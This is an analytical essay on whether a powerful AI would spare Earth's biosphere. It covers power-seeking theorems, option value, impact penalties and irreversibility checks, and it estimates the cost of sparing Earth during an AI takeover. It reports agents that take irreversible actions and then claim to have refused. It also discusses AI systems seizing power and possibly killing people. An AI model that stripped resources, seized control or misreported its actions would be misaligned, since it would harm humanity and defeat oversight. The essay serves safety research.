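The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI might gain far more from space, where it may be easier to collect sunlight and keep computers cool. But they argue that an agent that can exploit both space and Earth will do so unless stripping Earth takes more resources than it yields.

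They doubt that it would. By their figures, a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy, equal to only about ten days of sunlight. An AI looking for energy would gain more in the long run from covering the ground with solar panels than from burning the forest there.

This reply works if the AI is indifferent to Earth, because any gain is then reason enough to use Earth's resources. Abundance matters more if the AI cares about Earth a little. In Theorem 3, the AI compares the strength of its preference for keeping Earth with the increase from u to U(b), which is what it gains by adding Earth's resources to those it already has. If it has little use left for more energy, that gain is very small and a weak preference protects Earth. But a paperclip maximizer values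 its last tonne of steel as much as its first, so abundance elsewhere doesn't reduce what it gains by mining Earth. Even then, a fairly weak preference for keeping Earth might be enough, since Earth has only a tiny share of the solar system's sunlight and matter.

The model similarly implies that trade would not reliably prevent conflict between humans and an indifferent AI. Such an AI might buy ore from a forest's owners today, but it would take the ore by force once that used fewer resources than trading. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser both suggested that intelligent machines would cooperate with humans because cooperation benefits the machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that it may benefit a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

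### Valuing a place is different from leaving it alone

Giving a region a high weight does not necessarily keep it safe from the agent. In the Bit Universe, an agent that weights a region highly enough stops taking its resources for use elsewhere, but starts to rebuild the region itself.

Suppose region h starts as 101000, where each 1 is a patch of trees and each 0 is a clearing. An agent that is indifferent to h burns everything and leaves XXXXXX, or perhaps one unburned bit. An agent that gives h a high weight wants as many 1s as possible. If it has plenty of energy from elsewhere, it plants trees in every clearing and leaves 111111. If it has no outside energy, it burns two of the clearings to plant the other two, which leaves four 1s and two Xs. It never leaves two 0s, because it could burn one to turn the other into a 1. Someone who valued the original mix of trees and clearings loses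 it in every case.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever the agent values, "it does not leave region h alone", where h represents the place humans live. They expect the result to be bad for humans, whose preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that designers choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one. Resources would then flow into it from less favoured regions, which is "not obviously a bad thing". This is a fair point about hospitals, which people would like to have more resources. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants a valley to stay as it is, because machines sent to improve the valley would change it.

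The result depends on what the agent values about the region. The agent in the Bit Universe counts 1s, and more is always better. If its score for h were highest at 101000, it would leave h unchanged. The example therefore warns against goals that measure nature by a quantity, but it doesn't prove that every optimizer rebuilds what it values. Such goals are tempting because quantities are easy to measure. An AI that valued the tonnes of carbon stored in living plants would have a reason to replace natural grassland with fast-growing trees, because doing so would raise its score.

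### What "preserve" has to mean

Correcting this by scoring a region's present state highest would give the AI a reason to freeze an ecosystem that has to keep changing.

A more promising goal would be satisfied by any of a range of states, such as any in which the forest is healthy. But an optimizer is indifferent between states within the range, so it will choose whichever one frees the most resources. Suppose the rule is that h must keep at least two 1s. The agent burns all four clearings and leaves 1X1XXX, which satisfies the rule. Likewise, strong sustainability requires a minimum amount of nature. If that minimum is 60 units and nature now stands at 100, an optimizer with a use for the other 40 will take them and leave nature at the minimum.

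To avoid this, the designers could define the AI's goal by comparing the forest with the one that would have existed without the AI, and count any difference the AI caused as a loss. This allows trees to fall and species to migrate. It also means that the AI should let a natural wildfire burn, which some people who love the forest would not want. The designers would have to decide which kinds of outside help count as preservation.

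The model's utility function also scores only final states, so an AI that mines a forest and replants it perfectly before the end gets the same score as one that never touched it. Elliot's John would not rate the two outcomes equally, because he wants a forest that nobody has ever mined. The designers can fix this inside the model by making a record of past clearing part of the region's state. The Bit Universe already has something like this, because a burned bit stays an X for good. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that models like this one leave out desires about how an outcome comes about. When he includes such desires and chooses an agent's desires at random, he finds no general tendency to acquire resources.

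Designers could also give the AI absolute rules against certain actions. Tarsney notes that his analysis of power-seeking leaves out agents with preferences about their own actions. An AI with an absolute rule against clearing the forest would not break it for any gain elsewhere, and the rule gives it no reason to fill the clearings with trees. But the rule covers only the AI's own conduct, so it also gives the AI no reason to protect the forest from a fire or a rival. An aligned AI would probably need both such a rule and a goal of keeping the forest in existence. That goal would have to be strong enough to make the AI defend the forest without giving it a reason to redesign it.

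### Where the model is too simple

The model has only one agent that makes strategic choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it can cover other agents only if the main agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions in the regions where they live. No rival can threaten the agent's forest or reach the stars first. The agent also decides when to stop, so it loses nothing by starting slowly. In a race, ore mined early could build the machines that mine more ore, and an agent that went without it could lose territory as well as metal. This would increase the gap between U(b) and u, so the value placed on the forest might be high enough for an agent acting alone but too low for one with a rival.

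The model also assumes that the agent is a perfect optimizer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that it may be a poor guide to which plans a limited algorithm would find, though they expect a sufficiently powerful system to strip a region if it can work out how. An AI with limited intelligence could also destroy a place it values, such as a reef, by mistake. A satisficer, which accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold, is not clearly safer. It might leave a forest standing because it already had enough, but it might equally accept a plan that cleared the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that it could also meet its threshold by building a powerful optimizer to do the work.

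Real regions are harder to separate than those in the model. Rivers carry pollution, animals migrate, and warm water can kill a reef even if nobody takes anything from it. An AI trying to preserve the reef would therefore have to limit what it did in places it didn't value, so it would give up more than it does in the model.

Adding up the regions' scores is also a problem because it means the value of one forest can't depend on how many others remain. Many people would give up one of a hundred forests far more readily than the last one. The model can represent this only by treating all the forests as a single region. The parts of the biosphere depend on one another so heavily that the whole planet may have to be treated as one region too. Theorem 3 would then compare everything the AI could gain from exploiting Earth with the full difference between the best and worst states of Earth.

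## What should an AI protect before people have decided what they want?

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model knows from the start how much each region is worth to it, whereas goal-neutral accumulation is a strategy for people who don't yet know how much each region is worth to them. In the comments under his post, Christiano gave an example of the kind of instruction he means: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want."

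An AI shouldn't turn every forest into factories just because factories are useful for more purposes. People can sell a factory and spend the money on something else, but they can't buy back an ecosystem once its species are extinct. Clearing a forest now gives people more money but removes a choice they may turn out to care about.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out how to weigh that lost choice in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. A planner might build the road if it is worth more than the estimated average future value of the forests. Henry proved that planners who decide this way make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion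 about developing wild land.

The averages don't account for the possibility of learning. If the forests are still standing when people find out how much they value them, they can build the road only if that is better. The option value of the forests is the extra value of keeping that choice open when people expect to learn more before making it.

Suppose an AI can convert an ecosystem into industry now for a gain of 10, or later for a gain of 8. There is a 20% chance that people will turn out to value the ecosystem, in which case keeping it is worth 30. Otherwise keeping it is worth nothing.

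| Plan | If people value it (0.2) | If they don't (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep it forever | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, then convert anyway | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 30 | 8 | 12.4 |

If people will make up their minds in time, waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 8 = 12.4, so the AI should wait. If nobody will learn anything more, waiting is worth at most 8, so the AI should convert now.

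Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general reason. Someone who chooses after learning gets the best result in each case, while someone who chooses beforehand has to pick one plan for all cases. Writing E for expected value:

E[max(keep, convert)] ≥ max(E[keep], E[convert])

In the example, the left side is 12.4 and the right side is 8, so the option value is 4.4. Investment theorists use the same term for the net gain from waiting, which here is 12.4 − 10 = 2.4. Fisher argued that the two concepts are equivalent, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that they differ.

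If converting now were worth 13 instead of 10, the AI should convert, despite a one-in-five chance of destroying something worth 30. Even if converting now is worth only 10, the AI should do it if waiting would reduce the gain enough. Waiting is worth 6 plus 0.8 times the gain from converting later, so if that gain falls below 5, waiting is worth less than 10. An AI whose factories build more factories could plausibly lose half its gain by waiting.

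People also have to decide before the opportunity passes. If the probability that they do is r, waiting is worth 8 + 4.4r, which exceeds 10 only if r is above about 45%.

These calculations concern all-or-nothing choices. When an AI can clear any fraction of a forest, expecting to learn more can occasionally be a reason to clear more of it now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines the known exceptions and concludes that the genuine ones are rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

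The usual size of option value is less clear. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but it mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued benefits to the rest of the world and the growing scarcity of forest. Another study asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. To go ahead at once instead of taking a year to learn more, they implicitly required compensation of over 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. The sample is small, but the result shows that the chance to learn can also be a reason to delay an environmental project, since people can't easily recover money spent on a clean-up.

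In an open letter to future AIs that may not share human goals, Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) argues for sparing the biosphere because of its option value. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more, and restoring the biosphere later might take more resources than sparing it. This is a good argument for an AI that is unsure of its goals or might discover a use for living things, but a weak one for a paperclip maximizer, because it is already certain of its goal.

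### When the instructions leave something out

An aligned AI should therefore give the ecosystem some weight before anyone has decided to value it. But if its instructions mention only money, energy and computing power, it will give the ecosystem none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens next.

The model's world has L attributes that a person cares about, such as machines, forests and clean rivers. The person wants more of each, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. The person can tell a robot about only J of the L attributes. The robot then gradually rearranges the world to increase those J attributes.

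Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final arrangement, every attribute missing from its instructions ends up at its minimum. If any forest were left, the robot could get a higher score by clearing a little more and using the resources for machines.

Suppose a person values the world at m + f, where m is the amount of machinery and f is the amount of forest. Resources are limited, so m² + f² can't exceed 100. The robot's instructions cover only machinery.

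| Machinery (the robot's score) | Forest | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot's work helps at first, so a person who checked only the early results would see an improvement. The value then falls while the robot's score keeps rising.

Under further conditions, the person can end up below any given level of value. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or leave the person below that level. (Formally, for every level, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact.) Diminishing returns to every attribute are typically enough for this. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. In the table, the damage stops at 10 because the amount of forest can't fall below zero. Extinction limits the loss of the biosphere in the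 same way, so the worry there is that the AI will drive the biosphere to that minimum.

The review summary from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, mentions doubts about how well the results apply to real settings. The model is too optimistic about forests because it assumes the robot can always turn machines back into forest. Under that assumption, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps revising the instructions can reach the best possible world. In each round, the robot trades between the attributes the person currently cares about most and least, and leaves all the others alone. Once a real forest is completely gone, revising the instructions can't bring it back.

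Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that avoiding this through better instructions would take a prohibitive amount of information if a sufficiently capable AI has a fixed goal about outcomes. The goal would have to identify many safe outcomes, perhaps millions or billions, because the AI may be unable to bring about any particular one. Describing each could take terabytes.

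Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is too pessimistic for nature, since a person who wants one reef to survive probably wants the next one to survive too. They also consider an AI that can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the number of safe alternatives would still be very large. They acknowledge that designers can usually correct a particular failure after noticing it. That is enough when a program cheats on its tests, but not when a species has gone extinct, because the correction doesn't bring it back. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the AI's capabilities or having it keep learning what people want while it works.

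### Penalties for lost options

Designers could also discourage an AI from changing things that its instructions don't mention. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method called attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed. Designers give the AI a list of extra goals. The AI doesn't pursue them, but it pays a penalty for any action that changes how well it could:

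adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(a₀)

Here R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is the most the AI could expect to achieve on extra goal i after taking that action. The action a₀ is doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the extra goals are growing wild orchids and making steel, and the AI could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Clearing a forest would reduce its best orchid score to 0 and raise its best steel score to 14. These changes add up to 14, and dividing by 20 gives 0.7. If λ is 5, the penalty is 3.5, so the AI clears the forest only if doing so earns more than 3.5 in extra reward.

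This protects the forest even though nobody told the AI to protect forests, but only because one of the extra goals happens to depend on one. If none of them depended on deep-sea vents, the AI could destroy every vent without being penalized for the lost animals.

Part of the penalty in the example comes from the AI getting better at making steel, because the method counts gains in ability as well as losses. This conflicts with goal-neutral accumulation, which means becoming better able to pursue almost any goal. A related method, relative reachability, penalizes an AI only for reducing its ability to reach desirable states, so it would handicap the AI less in a competition.

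*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that methods like attainable utility preservation protect the AI's own options but not those of others. If an AI with a good seed bank cleared a forest, people who wanted the original forest would lose it, but the AI might receive only a small penalty because it could grow another.

The designers must also choose what to compare each action with. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the AI isn't penalized for inaction or penalized more than once for the same action. But an AI that had already breached a dam would not be penalized for leaving it unrepaired.

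Much recent work concerns how to keep penalties from making an AI useless. In experiments for *RLVP* (2026), AIs trained on a penalty alone never learned to complete the task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a milder trade-off among AI agents that do favors for one another. Some favors damaged the work of a team that wasn't there to object. A penalty reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

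Overman and Bayati replace the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They adjust λ automatically, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. They say this method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It would be a poor way to prevent extinctions, because the AI would have to cause some before it learned to be careful enough.

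### Asking before irreversible acts

An AI could also ask people before doing anything it can't undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that does this for AI agents working on a computer. The agent needs the user's approval for actions the developers label as always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but never for scrolling down a page. Clicking a button may or may not be irreversible, so another AI model decides whether the agent needs approval.

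Asking helps only if the AI recognizes an irreversible step before taking it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested agents in a puzzle where reading a record could permanently lock in a fact they needed to change. Several recent models could work out what each record would lock in, but did so reliably only when every record came with a reminder.

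Agents also depend on what their tools show them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports experiments in which a customer lookup returned only the first match and the newest models acted as though there were no others. An AI clearing land could make the same mistake if its survey listed the trees but not the beetles living in them.

External checks can prevent some of these errors. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after users falsely accused them of mistakes. Blocking destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

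Those users knew roughly what they wanted, but someone who has never thought about a forest may approve its destruction and regret it later. Wei Dai raised a general version of this problem in the comments under Christiano's post, arguing that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals. Christiano replied that he means the preferences people would have on reflection. But while neither the user nor the AI knows what those are, the AI still needs a reason to leave the forest standing. Asking people is also slow. An AI that builds thousands of factories a day would constantly have to wait for answers or ask people to approve more than they could examine.

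### Could this reasoning forbid everything?

People might come to value almost anything, including any particular pebble. If that were enough reason to wait, an AI could never use anything.

But the worked example doesn't imply that the AI should wait whenever something might be valuable. Let p be the probability that people will value the thing, V its value if they do, G the gain from converting it now, and L the gain from converting it later. If people will know in time, waiting is better when

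p × (V − L) > G − L

The right side is the loss from delay. For the ecosystem, the left side is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 and the right side is 2, so the AI should wait. For a gravel bed with the same payoffs but a probability of one in a thousand, the left side is 0.022, so the AI should dig.

The value V is also small for most things because there are others like them. Someone who came to love pebbles would lose almost nothing if the AI used one. But the biosphere has no duplicate, and many people already value it.

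Uncertainty about future tastes doesn't always favor restraint either. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a resource such as oil, which people value only for using it up. If the chances that future generations will want more or less of it balance, such as an even chance of wanting it 50% more or 50% less, the best rate of use is the same as if tastes would never change. So the mere possibility that tastes will change is not a reason to use ore or gravel more slowly. When people also value what is left in place, as they do with a forest, uncertainty can justify keeping more or less of it, depending on the details.

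Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If an AI postpones a mine that would supply hospitals, some patients who would have lived may die. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on reducing emissions but may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay sometimes means missing an opportunity.

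An AI should apply the test to whole plans as well as to individual sites, since each new restriction may slow industry more than the last. The AI can often take precautions that slow industry less than a complete ban would, such as surveying a site before digging, moving a mine to barren ground, or clearing only part of a forest.

A tiny chance that a pebble will turn out to be immensely sacred is not a good reason for an AI to change its plan and spare it. The pebble might equally turn out to be essential to some enormously valuable project, and there is no evidence for either possibility. There is plenty of evidence that people value the biosphere and can't replace it, so whether to spare it depends mostly on how harmful the delay would be.

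## What does sparing the Earth cost once industry has spread into space?

An AI that already has mines and factories on other planets, and no rival, gives up Earth's sunlight and matter if it leaves Earth alone. It may also have lost time by being careful on its way into space. That delay would be by far the larger loss, but even so it would be a minute fraction of what the AI could eventually reach.

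### Sunlight and matter

Earth catches a disc of sunlight with a radius R of 6,371 km. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of about 150 million km. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion.

Earth has about 0.2% of the total mass of the planets. Most of the rest is in Jupiter and Saturn, which consist mainly of hydrogen and helium. Lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter also takes about 28 times as much energy as lifting it off Earth. An AI that wanted rock and metal would probably start with the inner planets, and Earth makes up about half of their mass.

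| Planet | Share of the inner planets' mass | Energy to lift 1 kg off the surface for good |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3% | 9 million joules |
| Venus | 41% | 54 million joules |
| Earth | 51% | 63 million joules |
| Mars | 5% | 13 million joules |

Earth is therefore the largest supply of rock, but removing a kilogram from it takes about seven times as much energy as from Mercury. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan for spreading to other galaxies that starts by turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and launch material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors. These beam power back to the planet so the machines can launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that even if each batch takes five years to process, Mercury would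 be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The swarm uses less than 0.1% of the planets' mass, and none of it has to come from Earth.

Once the swarm existed, though, the AI would have ample energy to dismantle Earth. Lifting material gets easier as a planet shrinks, so the average energy per kilogram is about 60% of the figure in the table. Lifting all of Earth would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or roughly a week of the Sun's total output. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight into usable energy and that a tenth of this goes into lifting. At that rate, dismantling Earth would take about seven months.

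How much the AI would gain from using Earth depends on how far it can travel. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) estimates that a civilization starting from Earth today could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, whose stars give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth receives about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that, and its mass is less than one part in 10²⁶ of the mass of those stars. Earth is therefore a negligible share of the resources available to an AI that can reach other galaxies, though it holds half of the most convenient rock for one that stays near the Sun.

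### The cost of delay

The expansion of space is speeding up, so every year a few more galaxies pass the point where anything leaving Earth could still catch up with them. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years away. (Astronomers also describe it by how much the expansion has stretched the light from galaxies there, and *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same value as Ord, a redshift of about 1.8.) The limit moves inwards by about one light year per year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction lost each year is about

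3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Delay also wastes starlight. The Sun has roughly 5 billion years left, so each year of unused sunlight loses about the same proportion of its remaining light.

By this measure, a one-second delay is a greater loss than giving up Earth's sunlight and matter forever. Giving up the Sun's entire output would be about as great a loss as a two-millisecond delay.

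The important question is therefore how much sparing Earth would slow the AI down. In a comment on a post by Nate Soares, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for humans to survive would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He considers climate damage from the by-products of rapid industry a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. He added that the delay is hard to work out because it depends on how fast AI and industry are developing at the time.

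Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also compares three things an AI might preserve, and at Ord's rate of loss his estimates correspond to the following delays.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost | Equivalent delay |
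|---|---|---|
| People, as uploads only | About a trillionth of all resources, perhaps less | About two days |
| People, in living bodies | Well under a billionth | Less than a month, by his guess |
| Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | Less than about five years |

An AI whose goal is only to preserve people as uploads can let industry damage Earth as soon as it has scanned everyone. An AI that has to keep people in their bodies must build and supply shelters before the damage becomes lethal. Leaving Earth intact requires the AI to give up the most, because it has to limit the damage rather than only protect people from it, for as long as it has industry on Earth.

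Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and neither he nor Christiano derives the delay from a model of how industry would grow. But their conclusion would hold even if the delay were far longer than they estimate. If sparing Earth delayed the AI by a thousand years, it would lose about one part in 5 million of what it could reach. By Ord's figures, it would lose only about 0.02% even if the delay were a million years.

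Other decisions would matter far more than whether to spare the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 80% of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies, while probes launched at 99% could reach about 4.1 billion. An AI that chose the slower probes would give up more than four-fifths of the galaxies it could have reached with the faster ones. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster.

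Someone could object that the absolute loss matters most. At three galaxies a year, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. A utilitarian who would fill the planets around those stars with happy people may well think that a quarter of a galaxy is worth more than one biosphere. This objection is serious for anyone who sees value as proportional to resources, and such a person might want even an aligned AI to dig up Earth. It is much weaker for people who want many different things, because the biosphere would be one of those things and they would still have nearly all of the universe for the rest.

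### Is a gap for sunlight enough?

A finished Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block Earth's sunlight, so the AI would have to leave a gap. The gap would have to take up a much larger share of the swarm than Earth's share of the sunlight, because the Sun is far wider than Earth. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap would need a radius of about 430,000 km for everyone on Earth's day side to see the whole face of the Sun. That is about 1/70,000 of the swarm's area. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, but collectors farther out could catch it. The gap would also have to follow Earth around the Sun, which could be done by turning each collector edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun.

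Heat is a bigger problem. Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which they must radiate away as infrared light. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit uses its energy on the spot and radiates the heat evenly in all directions, Earth receives as much energy from the swarm as it used to receive from the Sun. Sunlight still coming through the gap doubles the total. Temperature depends on the fourth root of the energy absorbed, so Earth's average would rise by about 19%, from 288 kelvin (15°C) to about 342 kelvin (69°C). This estimate ignores changes in clouds and ice, but no forest could survive temperatures near that.

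Moving the swarm outside Earth's orbit would remove the need for a gap, but the swarm would then surround Earth and heat it. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) explains why a closed sphere at Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 400 kelvin. Earth absorbs sunlight over a disc and radiates heat from a surface four times as large. The sphere absorbs sunlight over its whole inner surface and loses heat to space only from an outer surface of the same size, so it has to be hotter than Earth.

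Ian Marius Peters's *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025) found that a complete sphere of solar panels outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 kelvin, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A rough calculation for a sphere just beyond Earth's orbit gives nearly the same answer. Each square metre of Earth would receive, on average, four times as much heat from the sphere as from the Sun, bringing the total to five times the present amount. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat received, and the fourth root of five is about 1.5, so Earth's average temperature would rise from 288 kelvin to about 430.

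Peters also describes a compromise, a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun that could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Its panels would cover 22% of the sphere, *pv magazine* reports. They would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, which is more than Mercury could supply, though Venus probably has several times that amount. A warming of nearly 3 kelvin would still badly damage coral reefs and many other ecosystems. Someone who wants today's biosphere to survive would therefore want a smaller swarm or some way to cool the planet, such as a shade that blocked infrared from the collectors but let sunlight through.

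So keeping Earth cool could deprive an AI of most of the Sun's power, which is vastly more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. This would matter a great deal if the AI planned to stay in the solar system, but much less if it mainly wanted the energy to reach other galaxies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a full swarm needs six hours to power the launch of fusion rockets towards every galaxy they could reach, if each rocket carries a 30-gram self-copying machine. With Peters's partial sphere, the same launch would take about two days. At Ord's rate, the delay would lose the AI about one part in a trillion of what it could otherwise reach.

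That result depends on the machines being so light. If they weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launch would take 11,400 years with their swarm and about 93,000 years with Peters's. The loss from the extra wait would be about one part in 60,000. But an AI with that much time could send a few probes to nearby stars and launch most of its fleet from there, where it could use all the starlight without overheating anything it wanted to preserve.

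### Would an indifferent AI pay so little?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AIs could kill everyone, argued against the view that they would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared an AI with Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had about $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light equivalent to $77 of that fortune. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing, but strangers can't count on it, because he has no particular reason to want to.

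Yudkowsky argues that an AI that doesn't care about life on Earth has no reason to leave a gap in its swarm of solar collectors for sunlight to reach the planet. The gap would give it slightly less energy for everything it does care about. He also argues that people couldn't reliably buy the sunlight, and compares trying to do so to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 in exchange for a cookie he could get for less elsewhere.

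Several readers disliked the example. One pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. But this supports Yudkowsky's narrower point, since Arnault chose the causes he gave to. Yudkowsky says Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and his wealth is weak evidence of whether he wants to. Similarly, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that is indifferent to a region will use it for any gain, however small.

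Christiano disagrees about how likely complete indifference is. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, so at least a tiny part of them might favor the civilization that built it. If sparing the Earth takes between a billionth and a trillionth of the available resources, that tiny part could be enough.

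Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because somebody else would reward it for doing so. He still puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, partly because the AI might kill people in order to win. One reader of his notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Experiments on today's systems could not easily settle this, because the preferences in question are too weak to affect ordinary behaviour.

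Another difficulty, which Soares raised in his exchange with Christiano, is that there are many ways to care a little about something, and most of them would involve changing it. His example was humans who decide to preserve the environment but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. This is more worrying for the biosphere than for people because people, unlike forests, could tell an AI that cared slightly about them whether they wanted to be redesigned.

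An AI that cares slightly about people also might not care about their planet. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little motivation to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter. Suppose the AI would give up one part in 10 billion of its resources to save people and nothing more to preserve nature. If building shelters delayed it by a month, it would lose about one part in 60 billion, so it would build them. If leaving Earth intact delayed it by a year, it would lose one part in 5 billion, twice its limit, so it would let the oceans boil.

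An aligned AI differs because it already cares about what its users want. If Christiano's figure of $100 a year for a trillionth of humanity's resources is right, a billionth is about $100,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing one or two park rangers. People already protect more than a sixth of the world's land, so they would surely pay such a small absolute cost to keep the biosphere.

### When would the cost be higher?

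The estimates assume a patient AI. If it instead values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value it gets by about one part in 1,200, some 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a slight motivation to keep people alive might not be enough. Aligned AI could face a similar problem, since many of its users will want results within their lifetimes. But people who care most about the next few decades also have more reason to care about the planet they will be living on.

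The estimates also assume that value is roughly proportional to resources. If people would get much less from their second galaxy than from their first, losing a few galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe to spare Earth would matter even less than the estimates suggest. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. That AI would have to give up its goal to spare the biosphere, however much it owned elsewhere.

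The figures also depend on how far anyone can travel. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that if space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Ord's calculation relies on the standard account of cosmic expansion, which he says is not settled. If the expansion didn't keep accelerating, delay might forfeit fewer resources. An AI confined to the Local Group would still have about 55 galaxies, so Earth would be a negligible part of its resources. Sparing Earth would be a substantial sacrifice only for an AI that can't leave the solar system and has a use for most of the rock in the inner planets.

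Finally, the estimates leave out competition. Christiano points out that going a couple of days faster hardly changes how much a whole society ends up with, but can give one competitor a much larger share.

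## What does protecting the biosphere cost while industry is still on Earth?

An industry that doubles every year grows by 6% in a month, though a month is negligible in the life of a galaxy. Early in a transition to advanced AI, nearly all of that industry is on Earth, so anything that limits industry there limits nearly all of its growth. At that stage, an AI has to fit each new mine, power station and chip factory around whatever it is protecting. Once it has mines on Mercury, it can leave Earth alone and still have plenty of ore.

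Technology can loosen most of these limits. Heat is the hardest to get around.

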